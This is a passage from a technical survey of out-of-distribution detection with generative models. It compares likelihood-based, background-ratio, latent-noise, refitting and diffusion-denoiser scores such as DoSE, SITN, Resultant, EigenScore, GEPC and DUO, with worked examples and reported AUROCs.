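Subtracting $L(x)$ can also make detection worse. If the OOD images are more complex than the ID images, it lowers the OOD images' scores. This is probably why Bomatter and colleagues found that, for a flow trained on SVHN, PNG correction reduced the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.980 to 0.729. For a flow trained on CelebA, it reduced the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN. The drop against SVHN is odd, since it suggests that PNG needs more bits for an image of a house number than for a face shrunk to the same size.

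This collapse did not occur in other experiments. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied PNG correction to a VAE and got 0.993 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and 0.759 for CelebA against CIFAR-10. The correction is the same, so the difference between the experiments must come from the model or from how the researchers prepared the images.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) instead measure simplicity by local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which an image can change and still be one the model could plausibly generate. According to Bomatter and colleagues, the method flags inputs that have high likelihood but lie in a low-dimensional region, because such a region holds negligible probability.

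Suppose region A is 1 unit wide in each of 100 directions, while region B is 1 unit wide in 40 directions and 0.1 in the other 60. B has $10^{-60}$ of A's volume. Even if the density in B is $10^{50}$ times higher, B holds only $10^{-10}$ as much probability as A, so the model almost never generates an image there. The rule therefore flags $x$ if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local dimension is small. Both cut-offs have to be set using ID data.

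For a flow, the dimension estimate requires the full matrix of derivatives, which has about 9.4 million entries for a 32 × 32 colour image. Bomatter and colleagues consider computing this matrix feasible for restricted designs such as Glow but not for modern continuous flows. The rule also cannot detect an OOD image whose likelihood and local dimension are both ordinary.

### Dividing by a background model

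A compressor is a crude second model, and a trained one might do better. Ren and colleagues proposed the score

$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{bg}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $p_{\text{bg}}$ is a background model. The reasoning is that most of an image's log-likelihood comes from background pixels, which say little about its content. To train the background model, one replaces a random share of the pixels in the ID images with random values. This destroys the objects but should preserve the general statistics of the background, so the background contribution cancels in the ratio. The user has to train the second model and choose the share of pixels to replace; Morningstar and colleagues used 15%, the middle of the range that had worked for Ren and colleagues.

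On their Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of plain likelihood's against CIFAR-100, CelebA, SVHN and ImageNet images, so the background term evidently had little effect on how the images were ranked. Against SVHN, the ratio's AUROC was 0.064. They suggest that the method suits autoregressive models better because those models split the likelihood into a term for each pixel.

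The choice of perturbation can matter more than the choice of method. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and background models on images perturbed in different ways. They then tested them on CelebA faces at several brightness levels. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Background model trained on | Faces at 0.2 × brightness | Original faces | Faces at 1.8 × brightness |
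|---|---|---|---|
| Images with random pixels | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
| Blurred images | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

With random pixels, the detector classifies nearly all dark faces as ID and flags most bright ones as OOD, while with blurring it does the reverse. Neither version detects faces, and choosing between them requires OOD data.

The ratio works well if the background model is right. Chen and colleagues replaced the background model with one trained on the actual OOD dataset. Over 92 pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 0.991 with VAEs, 0.999 with PixelCNN and 0.998 with RealNVP. The OOD data aren't available in advance, so this is only a theoretical limit, but it shows that the difficulty lies in finding a suitable background model. Because the entropy of the OOD data cancels in the ratio, the average score on those data is positive only if the background model fits them better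 than the original model does. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs to fit house numbers or faces.

For a language model fine-tuned for one task, the general-purpose model it started from is a much better background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang et al., 2024) subtracts a text's log-likelihood under the fine-tuned model from its log-likelihood under this base model, and a higher score suggests that the text is out of distribution. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about bank accounts. A long banking question might have a log-likelihood of −60 under the base model and −42 after fine-tuning, for a score of −18. A short remark about football might go from −20 to −21, for a score of +1. The football remark has the higher likelihood under the fine-tuned model,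 mainly because it is shorter, but the likelihood ratio correctly ranks it as further out of distribution.

This version requires only the base checkpoint and one extra model evaluation per text, with no further training. The base model was trained on text about most subjects, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the distribution of unknown OOD data. The method should work less well on off-topic text in the same format as the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning also raises the likelihood of that format. The method applies to an image model only if that model was fine-tuned from a broader one that also gives likelihoods, which is rare.

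### Several statistics at once

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent term $\log p_z(f(x))$ and the determinant term, so two different images can have the same total. If ID images map exactly to Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the latent term averages −4,359 with a standard deviation of 39. Suppose an OOD image has a latent term 400 above the ID average and a determinant term 400 below the ID average. Its log-likelihood equals the ID average, but its latent term is about ten standard deviations above the mean.

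Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in a Glow trained on CelebA. CIFAR-10 images had similar totals to the faces but were easy to separate in a plot of one term against the other. Their method, density of states estimation (DoSE), computes several statistics $T_1, \dots, T_J$ for each training image, fits a smoothed histogram $\hat{q}_j$ to each, and adds up how improbable a new image's values are:

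$$s(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log \hat{q}_j(T_j(x))$$

For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE there are five, including the reconstruction term, the KL term and a tighter estimate of the likelihood. Adding the logs treats the statistics as independent. They are not, so the paper also tests fitting a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID values of all the statistics jointly.

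On CelebA against CIFAR-10, the histogram version had an AUROC of 0.861 and the joint version 0.949, compared with 0.634 for typicality. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the figures were 0.973 and 0.955. Both versions failed on data closer to the training set. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.57 against CIFAR-100 and about 0.53 against upside-down CIFAR-10 images.

DoSE did worse when Bomatter and colleagues reran its histogram version on continuous flows. It scored 0.802 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, barely above typicality, and 0.432 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the original paper had reported 0.976. Most of that gap has little to do with DoSE, because plain likelihood on the same pair also fell, from 0.914 to 0.496. Kirichenko and colleagues had measured 0.53 for likelihood on this pair using Glow.

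Differences in resizing could explain this. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels, because enlarging the smaller images would make them blurry and easy to detect. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair dropped from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers switched from enlarging to shrinking.

A test statistic can also be computed from the model's gradients. At the end of training, small changes to the parameters no longer improve the fit to the ID data, so the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters roughly cancel across training images. Training on an input with a large gradient would move the parameters away from their trained values. Bergamin and colleagues (2022) combine a gradient test of this kind with the typicality test, so an input with ordinary likelihood can still be flagged because of its gradient.

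ROSE, the detector of Choi and colleagues, uses the gradient alone. It approximates how much the model would gain from adding $x$ to its $N$ training images. With a single parameter, let $g$ be the gradient for $x$ and $F$ the average squared gradient over ID data. Moving the parameter by $\Delta$ gains about $g\Delta$ on the new image and loses about $\tfrac{1}{2} N F \Delta^2$ on the old ones. The best move is $\Delta = g/(NF)$, for a net gain of $g^2/(2NF)$. With many parameters, and without the constant factor, this becomes

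$$s(x) = g^\top F^{-1} g$$

where $F$ is now a matrix, the Fisher information. It is far too big to invert for a network with millions of parameters, so ROSE approximates it layer by layer. It then standardises each layer's score by its ID mean and standard deviation and reports the largest. Each test image needs one backward pass, and the parameters never change. (Approximate mass, a related quantity, uses the gradient with respect to the input instead.)

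In the brightness experiment, ROSE's AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976, varying less than that of the background models. It was lowest, and still far from perfect, for faces at or near their original brightness.

### Testing the latent noise

A flow should turn in-distribution images into Gaussian noise, so a detector can check whether the latent vector $z = f(x)$ looks like noise. The simplest check is whether its norm is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried this on their CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images, while the typicality test flagged every batch.

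The norm is a weak check because many vectors with the right norm look nothing like noise. The previous section gave the example of a vector with every coordinate equal to 1, which a look at the average would expose. Now alternate the signs:

$$z = (1, -1, 1, -1, \dots, 1, -1)$$

This vector has 3,072 entries, which average exactly zero, and a norm of 55.4. Its density under the standard Gaussian is typical of a random draw. But about a third of the entries in such a draw should lie beyond ±1, and none of this vector's entries do.

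A subtler case is a set of 3,072 independent normal draws sorted from lowest to highest. Sorting doesn't change their norm, average or histogram, so the sorted values pass any test that ignores order. But each coordinate is now almost equal to its neighbour, which would almost never happen with independent draws.

Bomatter and colleagues use one test for each of these defects in their detector, SITN. It treats the $D$ coordinates of a single latent vector as $D$ separate draws from a standard normal distribution, which is why it needs only one image. The first test is the Anderson–Darling statistic. It sorts the coordinates and converts the $i$-th smallest to $u_i$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below it. For genuine noise the $u_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the statistic grows as they depart from that:

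$$S_{\text{AD}} = -\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} (2i-1) \ln\big[ u_i \, (1 - u_{D+1-i}) \big] - D$$

Genuine noise gives a value of about 1, and the alternating vector about 550.

The second test checks for dependence between coordinates. It computes the vector's power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The result, $S_{\text{CV}}$, is about 1 for independent noise. For the sorted vector it is roughly 18, because nearly all the variation is at low frequencies. For the alternating vector it is 55, because all the power is at a single frequency.

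SITN converts each statistic to its quantile among ID calibration images and takes the larger of the two as the detection score. An image at the 60th percentile on the first statistic and the 99th on the second scores 0.99. The method fits only the two sets of quantiles. It just needs to run the flow backwards, without computing a likelihood.

With flows trained on CIFAR-10, SITN reached an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. With flows trained on CelebA, it reached 0.910 against CIFAR-10 and 0.986 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues also tested 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression artefacts, applied to CIFAR-10 photographs. SITN averaged 0.85, ahead of DoSE at 0.78, typicality at 0.69 and likelihood at 0.59. SITN was weakest on altered contrast, where it scored 0.60 and both typicality and DoSE did better.

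SITN also fails on some ID images. The flow does not turn large flat backgrounds into proper Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the first test flags these images as OOD. The flat areas remain visible in the latent vector, which the paper tentatively attributes to the network architecture.

That defect also suggests why the method works. Applying a fixed rotation to the latent vectors of any trained flow produces a new flow that still maps ID images to Gaussian noise and gives every image the same likelihood, because rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes. But a suitable rotation could turn the alternating vector into one that passes both tests. The tests therefore depend on how training happens to arrange the latent space, which the likelihood does not determine. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, images that failed the second test left checkerboard patterns in the noise, so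 the network seems to preserve some of the images' spatial structure. A flow that scrambled its latent coordinates more thoroughly could fit the data equally well and be useless for SITN.

Bomatter and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the false positive rate. They use half of the calibration set for the quantiles and the other half for the threshold. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, the bound is about 14.6 percentage points above the target rate, so a test with a 5% target is only guaranteed to stay below roughly 20%. The rates they measured were much closer to the target.

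The bound is looser than necessary because it includes errors in the quantiles from the first half. Those errors change which images score highly, but not the false positive rate, since the threshold comes from fresh ID images scored in the same way. Counting only the error from the second half gives a margin of about 2.7 points. Any detection score in this section could have the same guarantee if its threshold were set on held-out ID data.

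Kurscheidt and Vergari, in *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, propose a latent test that also checks the flow. If the flow fits the data, the test's p-values on held-out ID data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An uneven spread shows that the latent vectors do not follow the noise distribution the flow assumes. For detection they recalibrate the statistic, and they recommend using the resulting p-values only when the fit is good enough. A check like this could reveal a problem such as the flat backgrounds before anyone relied on the detector.

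### Refitting the model to each input

Likelihood regret measures how much a VAE's likelihood estimate improves when one refits the encoder to a single test image. ROSE approximates a similar gain without moving any parameters. Chen and colleagues, who developed a similar idea independently of likelihood regret, refit the whole model instead. Their single-shot fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Copy the trained parameters $\theta$ to a temporary model $\gamma$.
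2. Make a batch of shifted and rotated copies of the test image, and take one training step on it to raise the likelihood.
3. Repeat this for 64 steps, with a new batch each time.
4. Compute the score and discard $\gamma$.

$$s(x) = \log p_\gamma(x) - \log p_\theta(x) + \frac{\beta}{\sigma} \left| \log p_\theta(x) - \mu \right|$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ID log-likelihood, $\sigma$ measures its spread, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The first two terms are the gain from refitting, and the last is a small typicality term. The refitted model is in effect a background model built for one image. It approximates the model of the OOD data in the ideal ratio, using that image, the only possible OOD example available at test time.

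Since the method does not depend on an encoder, it also works for autoregressive models and flows. Its average AUROC over the 92 dataset pairs was 0.958 with VAEs, 0.976 with PixelCNN and 0.943 with RealNVP. Likelihood inversion, or something close to it, affected 28 of those pairs, so the averages cover many difficult cases. But Chen and colleagues included only pairs that an ordinary classifier trained on both datasets could separate with an AUROC of at least 0.999, so the averages don't measure performance on near-OOD data.

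A method that takes 64 training steps for every input leaves the saved checkpoint unchanged, but it is not plug-and-play in any useful sense. It took about 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.36 seconds for plain likelihood. Unlike a frozen model, it also needs a working training set-up wherever the detector runs.

### Do the repairs cost anything where likelihood already works?

Most of these scores are designed to fix likelihood inversion, so papers test them on the dataset pairs where it occurs. Li and colleagues (*Resultant*) also test each pair in reverse. A model trained on SVHN separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly by likelihood alone, so a replacement score can do little better and may do worse. The table compares their VAE results with those of Bomatter and colleagues for continuous flows. It reports AUROCs, and each column lists the ID dataset first.

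| Detection score | VAE, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | VAE, SVHN / CIFAR-10 | Flow, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Flow, SVHN / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.999 | 0.105 | 0.980 |
| Typicality | – | – | 0.790 | 0.954 |
| PNG correction | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.782 | 0.729 |
| Background ratio | 0.298 | 0.979 | – | – |
| Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Layer ratio | 0.942 | 0.347 | – | – |
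| WAIC (five models) | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.332 | 0.745 |
| DoSE | – | – | 0.802 | 0.984 |
| SITN | – | – | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| Resultant | 0.945 | 0.999 | – | – |

The layer ratio has by far the largest loss. It uses a VAE with several layers of latent variables and subtracts a likelihood estimate in which the upper layers generate the lower ones, instead of the encoder inferring them from the image. It is among the best scores on the hard pair but does worse than chance on the easy one. Someone who saw only the first column would choose it over likelihood regret, which is much safer.

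Smaller losses can still matter. Likelihood regret's drop from 0.999 to 0.948 means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. For typicality, some loss is almost unavoidable. Some of a two-sided test's false alarms are ID images with unusually high likelihoods, and when every OOD image has a low likelihood, flagging high likelihoods detects none of them.

When the flow was trained on SVHN, SITN and DoSE were slightly better than likelihood at detecting CIFAR-10 and about as good at detecting CelebA, scoring 0.996 and 0.997 compared with 0.999 for likelihood. When the flow was trained on CelebA, SITN was better than likelihood at detecting CIFAR-10, but DoSE was slightly worse, scoring 0.717 compared with 0.728 for likelihood.

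WAIC, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, is the least consistent across studies. It requires training several models, then averages the log-likelihood over them and subtracts its variance, on the theory that the models disagree more about OOD inputs. It reached 0.943 with VAEs on the hard pair but only 0.332 with flows, and Morningstar and colleagues got 0.143 with Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the originally published results either. In the continuous flows, the variance was about the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so subtracting it barely changed how the two datasets compared.

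Resultant, the method that gives the paper of Li and colleagues its name, aims to avoid these losses by keeping the VAE's likelihood bound and adjusting two parts of it:

$$S_R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, \hat{q}_{\text{ID}}(z)\big) + k\,C(x)$$

A higher $S_R$ means that an image is more ID-like, so the detection score is $-S_R$. The first adjustment replaces the Gaussian prior with $\hat{q}_{\text{ID}}$, a distribution fitted to the latent vectors of the ID training images. These vectors do not fill the Gaussian evenly, and the Gaussian can also cover the latent vectors of OOD images, so the fitted distribution penalises OOD images more.

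The second adjustment is a complexity term, $C(x)$. It depends on $n(x)$, the number of components that a simple matrix compressor needs to reproduce the image to a set accuracy, and on $n_{\text{ID}}$, a reference number chosen on the ID data. The term equals $n(x)/n_{\text{ID}}$ for images simpler than the reference and $2 - n(x)/n_{\text{ID}}$ for more complex ones, so it peaks at the reference and falls on both sides. PNG correction instead lowers the OOD score of every complex image. The constant $k$, also set using ID data, puts the term on the same scale as the likelihood.

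Resultant matched or beat likelihood on all five hard pairs and all five reversals. PNG correction did slightly better than Resultant on CelebA against CIFAR-10 (0.759 compared with 0.756). On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the layer ratio scored 0.721, Resultant 0.712 and likelihood 0.572, so none of them is reliable on that pair.

The paper's theoretical argument that Resultant always detects OOD data at least as well as likelihood is weaker than its experimental results. It measures a score by the gap between its ID and OOD averages, and argues that Resultant's gap is at least as large as the log-likelihood's. But a larger gap does not imply better detection. For example, doubling the log-likelihood doubles the gap without changing the AUROC. The argument also requires ID images to have a higher average $C(x)$ than OOD images. The peaked shape of $C(x)$ makes this more likely, but cannot guarantee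 it for an unknown OOD dataset of similar complexity.

Resultant leaves the VAE's weights unchanged, but $\hat{q}_{\text{ID}}$ is a recurrent neural network that must be trained separately on the latent vectors. Because this is more than a simple statistic, the full method falls just outside the definition of plug-and-play. Without the fitted prior, the complexity term alone scored 0.878 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.999 with the datasets swapped. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, it scored only 0.341, while the full method scored 0.992.

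## What can be read from a fixed diffusion model?

A diffusion model's network removes noise from images, so a detector can add noise to an input and measure how the network responds. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a noise level and add Gaussian noise to the input: $x_t = x + \sigma_t z$, where $z$ is a standard normal vector.
2. Run the network on $x_t$ and subtract the noise it predicts: $D(x_t) = x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$.
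3. Compare $D(x_t)$ with $x$, and usually repeat this at other noise levels.

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. An ideal denoiser returns their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. With little noise the candidates are almost identical and the average is sharp, while with heavy noise it is a blur. Because the predicted noise is a scaled gradient of the log-density, the denoised image can also be written as

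$$D(x_t) = x_t + \sigma_t^2 \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$$

A network evaluation is one run of the network on one image, and it is the usual unit of compute for these detectors. Some detectors need fewer than 20 evaluations per input, and others need thousands.

### Reconstruction error

The simplest detection score is the squared distance between $x$ and $D(x_t)$. It assumes that a denoiser trained on ID images restores them more accurately than other images. Two groups built detectors on this assumption in 2023, using networks trained on the ID data. Graham and colleagues add noise to the image at several levels, use the model to denoise each noisy version step by step, and compare the results with the original. Liu and colleagues mask part of the image, fill it in with the model, and compare the result with the original. Both detectors are slow. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026)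 reports 350 network evaluations and 3.6 seconds per image for Graham's detector, and 10,000 evaluations and 191 seconds for Liu's.

Javid and colleagues also show how reconstruction error can be lower for OOD images than for ID images. Let $D_P$ be the ideal denoiser for the ID distribution $P$, and $D_Q$ the ideal denoiser for the OOD distribution $Q$. The detector has only $D_P$, but $D_Q$ is useful for the analysis. For an OOD image, the error of $D_P$ splits into two parts:

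$$x - D_P = (x - D_Q) + (D_Q - D_P)$$

Given the noisy image, $x - D_Q$ averages to zero, because $D_Q$ is the average of the possible clean images. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square and average. Subtracting the ID error gives the gap between OOD and ID error:

$$\text{gap} = \Big( \mathbb{E}_Q\|x - D_Q\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_P\|x - D_P\|^2 \Big) + \mathbb{E}_Q\|D_Q - D_P\|^2$$

The bracket compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser. The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser. It is never negative, because it equals $\sigma_t^4$ times the average squared difference between the two gradients of the log-density. If OOD images are easy enough to denoise, the bracket is negative and outweighs the penalty, so the ordering reverses. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula for likelihood has the same structure, with entropy in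 place of denoising difficulty, so switching from likelihood to reconstruction error doesn't remove the problem by itself.

The Gaussian example from earlier shows the reversal. ID data follow $N(0, I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, OOD data follow $N(0, 0.25I)$, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The ideal ID denoiser halves the noisy vector, and the ideal OOD denoiser multiplies it by 0.2. The average squared errors are:

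- 1,536 for ID data with the ID denoiser
- 614 for OOD data with the OOD denoiser
- 960 for OOD data with the ID denoiser

The difference in difficulty is $614 - 1536 = -922$, and the penalty for using the wrong denoiser is $960 - 614 = 346$. The gap is their sum, $-576$, so a one-sided test on reconstruction error ranks the OOD data as more familiar than the in-distribution data.

Javid and colleagues measured the same terms with trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. They used a denoiser trained on SVHN as $D_Q$. The SVHN images were easier to denoise than the CIFAR images, and the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. Reconstruction error alone gave an AUROC of 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.122 with CIFAR-100.

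More noise doesn't necessarily help. In the limit of heavy noise, the denoiser returns the average ID image whatever the input, so the error is the distance from that image. The OOD error minus the ID error, on average, is then the total pixel variance of the OOD data, minus that of the ID data, plus the squared distance between the two average images. SVHN has less pixel variance than CIFAR-10 and roughly the same average image, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 would still have a lower error on SVHN.

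However, the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.944 for Graham's detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A likely reason is that the detector runs the full generation process instead of a single denoising step. That process ends in one plausible image rather than an average of many, and the comparison takes perceptual quality into account, so the formula for squared error doesn't apply directly. The detector still failed on similar classes, with AUROCs of 0.618 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.462 with the datasets swapped.

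### Gradients across noise levels

The denoised image minus the noisy one is $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient of the log-density. The norm of this gradient, called the approximate mass of the noisy image, therefore measures how far the network moves the image, without comparing the denoised image with the original. Multiscale score matching (2021) computes the norm at several noise levels and fits a density to the resulting vectors on in-distribution data. It needs about ten network evaluations.

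In the Gaussian example, the squared norm of the gradient averages 1,536 for ID data, with a standard deviation of 39, and 960 for OOD data. A one-sided test that flags large gradients fails because the gradient is smaller for OOD data. Fitting a density to the ID values makes the test two-sided. That density would give 960 practically no probability, because it is almost fifteen standard deviations below the ID average.

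DiffPath (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) follows an image along a path to noise. Instead of adding random noise, it computes the path deterministically, using the network's own predictions at each step. It then measures the size of the predictions along the path and their rate of change:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \|\partial_t \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2}$$

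If the network predicts the same vector at every step, the rate of change is zero. If the vectors keep the same length but point in different directions, the rate of change is large, while the size statistic is unchanged. Abdi and colleagues' detector, described in the first section, is a variant of this method.

DiffPath needs about ten evaluations and does not require a network trained on the ID data. It uses one network for many ID datasets and refits only the density for each, which works if the paths of ID and OOD images differ under that network. Whether this saves much in practice depends on factors covered later.

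In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined both statistics with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. Both were lower for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images, while the values for CIFAR-100 largely overlapped with those for CIFAR-10. Fitting a density fixes the reversal but not the overlap, and DiffPath's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was only 0.554 in their experiments.

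A gradient can also show whether an unusual input matters for a particular task. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine the gradient of the log-density with the derivatives of a fixed classifier $f$:

$$\Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x)^\top \nabla f(x)$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the sum of the classifier's second derivatives. Under mild conditions, the expression averages zero over ID data. It responds mainly to shifts in directions that change the classifier's output, so it can miss a large shift that leaves the output unchanged. Individual ID images can still have large values, so a single-image test needs a threshold from held-out ID data. With a diffusion model, the gradient comes from a noisy image while the classifier's derivatives come from the clean one, which biases the expression on ID inputs. Kozyra and Reinert correct for this by subtracting the average over training data.

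### Curvature and posterior covariance

A denoiser returns the average of the possible clean images, but the spread of those images can also be informative. This spread is the posterior covariance, and an identity due to Miyasawa connects it to the denoiser's derivatives:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2 \frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t} = \sigma_t^2 \left( I + \sigma_t^2 \nabla^2 \log p_t(x_t) \right)$$

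The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, describes how the denoised image changes when the noisy image changes slightly. If $x$ is a single standard normal number and the noise has standard deviation 1, then $D(x_t) = x_t/2$. The slope is 0.5, so the clean value has variance 0.5 given the noisy one. The right-hand side expresses the same information through the curvature of the log-density.

SCOPED, by Barkley and colleagues, uses the ratio of gradient size to curvature. It requires two network evaluations and two Jacobian-vector products. Its published results come from one network trained on CelebA.

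EigenScore, the detector of Shoushtari and colleagues, uses the largest eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances in the directions where the clean image is most uncertain. EigenScore estimates the top three eigenvalues without computing the full matrix. For a direction $v$ and a small number $c$, it evaluates

$$\frac{D(x_t + c v) - D(x_t - c v)}{2c}$$

This approximates the Jacobian times $v$. EigenScore uses a network trained on the ID data. It starts with three random directions, replaces each with its response, makes the three responses orthogonal, and repeats. Each round turns them towards the directions that the network amplifies most, until they approximate the leading eigenvectors. The detector averages the eigenvalues over up to 20 noisy copies, standardises them at each noise level using ID data, and adds them up. Javid and colleagues reported 7,000 evaluations and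 9.5 seconds per image.

The theoretical argument for EigenScore has a gap. Shoushtari and colleagues prove that a denoiser matched to a set of images has a lower error on them than a mismatched one, and conclude that an ID denoiser has a larger expected error on OOD images than on ID images. But the proof compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector uses one denoiser on two kinds of image, which may differ in difficulty. Javid and colleagues put this difference in the bracket, and Shoushtari is an author of both papers. In the experiments for *EigenScore*, reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.652, compared with 0.834 for the eigenvalues.

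The covariance doesn't have to be larger for OOD inputs either. In the Gaussian example, the denoiser halves every vector, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere and the covariance contains no information about the input, even though the OOD data are easy to detect from the gradient's norm.

Javid and colleagues prove that the covariance works when OOD data lie midway between two groups of ID data. Suppose ID values are $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, OOD values are 0, and the noise has standard deviation 2. For a noisy value of 1, the denoiser predicts 0.24, which is closer to 0 than to $+1$, so it reconstructs the OOD value better. But the posterior variance is 0.94, close to its maximum of 1, because $-1$ and $+1$ are both plausible clean values. For a noisy value of 4, the variance falls to 0.42. Noisy OOD values are near zero more often than noisy ID values, so their average variance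 is higher even though their reconstruction error is lower.

Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 on twelve pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. Their detector scored 0.884 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where earlier diffusion detectors had scored between 0.55 and 0.62. However, they chose the noise levels and averaging method separately for each pair, using validation data that included 500 OOD images. With the same settings for every pair, the average fell to 0.834. Most of the loss came from CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which dropped from 0.700 to 0.448. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only fell to 0.869, so the near-OOD improvement does not depend on the tuning.

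### Consistency under image transformations

Suppose that turning a photograph upside down makes it neither more nor less probable under the ID distribution. Then the gradient of the log-density at the upside-down image should be the original gradient turned upside down. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test whether a trained network has this property at a given input. For a transformation $g$ and the network's gradient estimate $s_\theta$, they compute

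$$r_g(x_t) = g^{-1} s_\theta(g x_t, t) - s_\theta(x_t, t)$$

The detector adds noise to the image, transforms the noisy image, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output, and compares the result with the network's output for the untransformed image. It uses seven transformations: the identity, two flips, two rotations and two one-pixel shifts. The score at a given noise level is the squared difference divided by the squared size of the gradient.

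GEPC selects noise levels using only ID data. For each candidate level, it computes the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and keeps the levels where this ratio is smallest. Each noise level requires eight evaluations, one for the untransformed image and seven for the transformations, so the published version with 16 evaluations uses two levels.

Rouzoumka and colleagues use the example of a Gaussian whose centre moves from zero to $\mu$. The average size of its gradient stays the same, but the gradient is no longer consistent under $x \to -x$. This example is misleading because it uses the gradient of the shifted distribution, which the detector doesn't have. A network that has learned the centred Gaussian exactly outputs the gradient $-x/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. This gradient is consistent at every input, so GEPC would not detect the shift, while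 the gradient's norm would grow with it.

The method therefore relies on imperfect networks. Rouzoumka and colleagues expect a network to be consistent near its training data, where the loss constrains it, and inconsistent elsewhere. A network designed to be exactly symmetric would make the detector useless. The one-pixel shifts may already contribute little, since convolutional networks process shifted images almost identically by design.

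The main GEPC experiments use one network trained on CelebA for all in-distribution (ID) datasets and change only the calibration. GEPC averaged an AUROC of 0.908 over nine dataset pairs. It reached 1.000 on all three pairs with CelebA as ID data, but only 0.554 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. In the same table, DiffPath averaged 0.918 and multiscale score matching 0.928, each with ten evaluations, so GEPC did not improve on the older methods overall.

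GEPC produces a map of where the inconsistency occurs. Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a network trained on LSUN, a collection of ordinary photographs, to radar images of the sea. The maps had low values over open water and highlighted ships and wakes.

### Sensitivity of internal features

A network's final output can hide differences that are visible in earlier layers. DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, therefore applies small changes to the noisy image and measures the response of an internal layer $\phi$:

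$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_t + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_t - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}$$

It uses 32 random directions $v_j$ and adds up the squared response along the three strongest directions. This is the sensitivity score.

Sensitivity can separate ID from OOD inputs even when the layer's values cannot. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, where a feature is $\phi(x) = x$, and OOD inputs are uniform between 2 and 2.5, where the same feature is $\phi(x) = 2(x - 2)$. The feature's values are uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two groups. But the feature's slope is 1 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs.

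In the trained CIFAR networks, sensitivity at internal layers was higher for SVHN than for in-distribution images, as intended. At the final output, the difference was close to zero or had the wrong sign.

DUO combines sensitivity with ordinary reconstruction error, using a network trained on the ID data. It chooses all its settings from 500 ID calibration images:

1. Rotate and flip the calibration images to make stand-ins for OOD data. For each candidate layer, measure how well sensitivity separates them from the originals, and choose the best layer.
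2. For that layer, keep the three noise levels at which sensitivity varies least relative to its mean, the same rule as in GEPC.
3. Standardise the sensitivity score and the reconstruction error to $z_J$ and $z_R$, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the calibration images.
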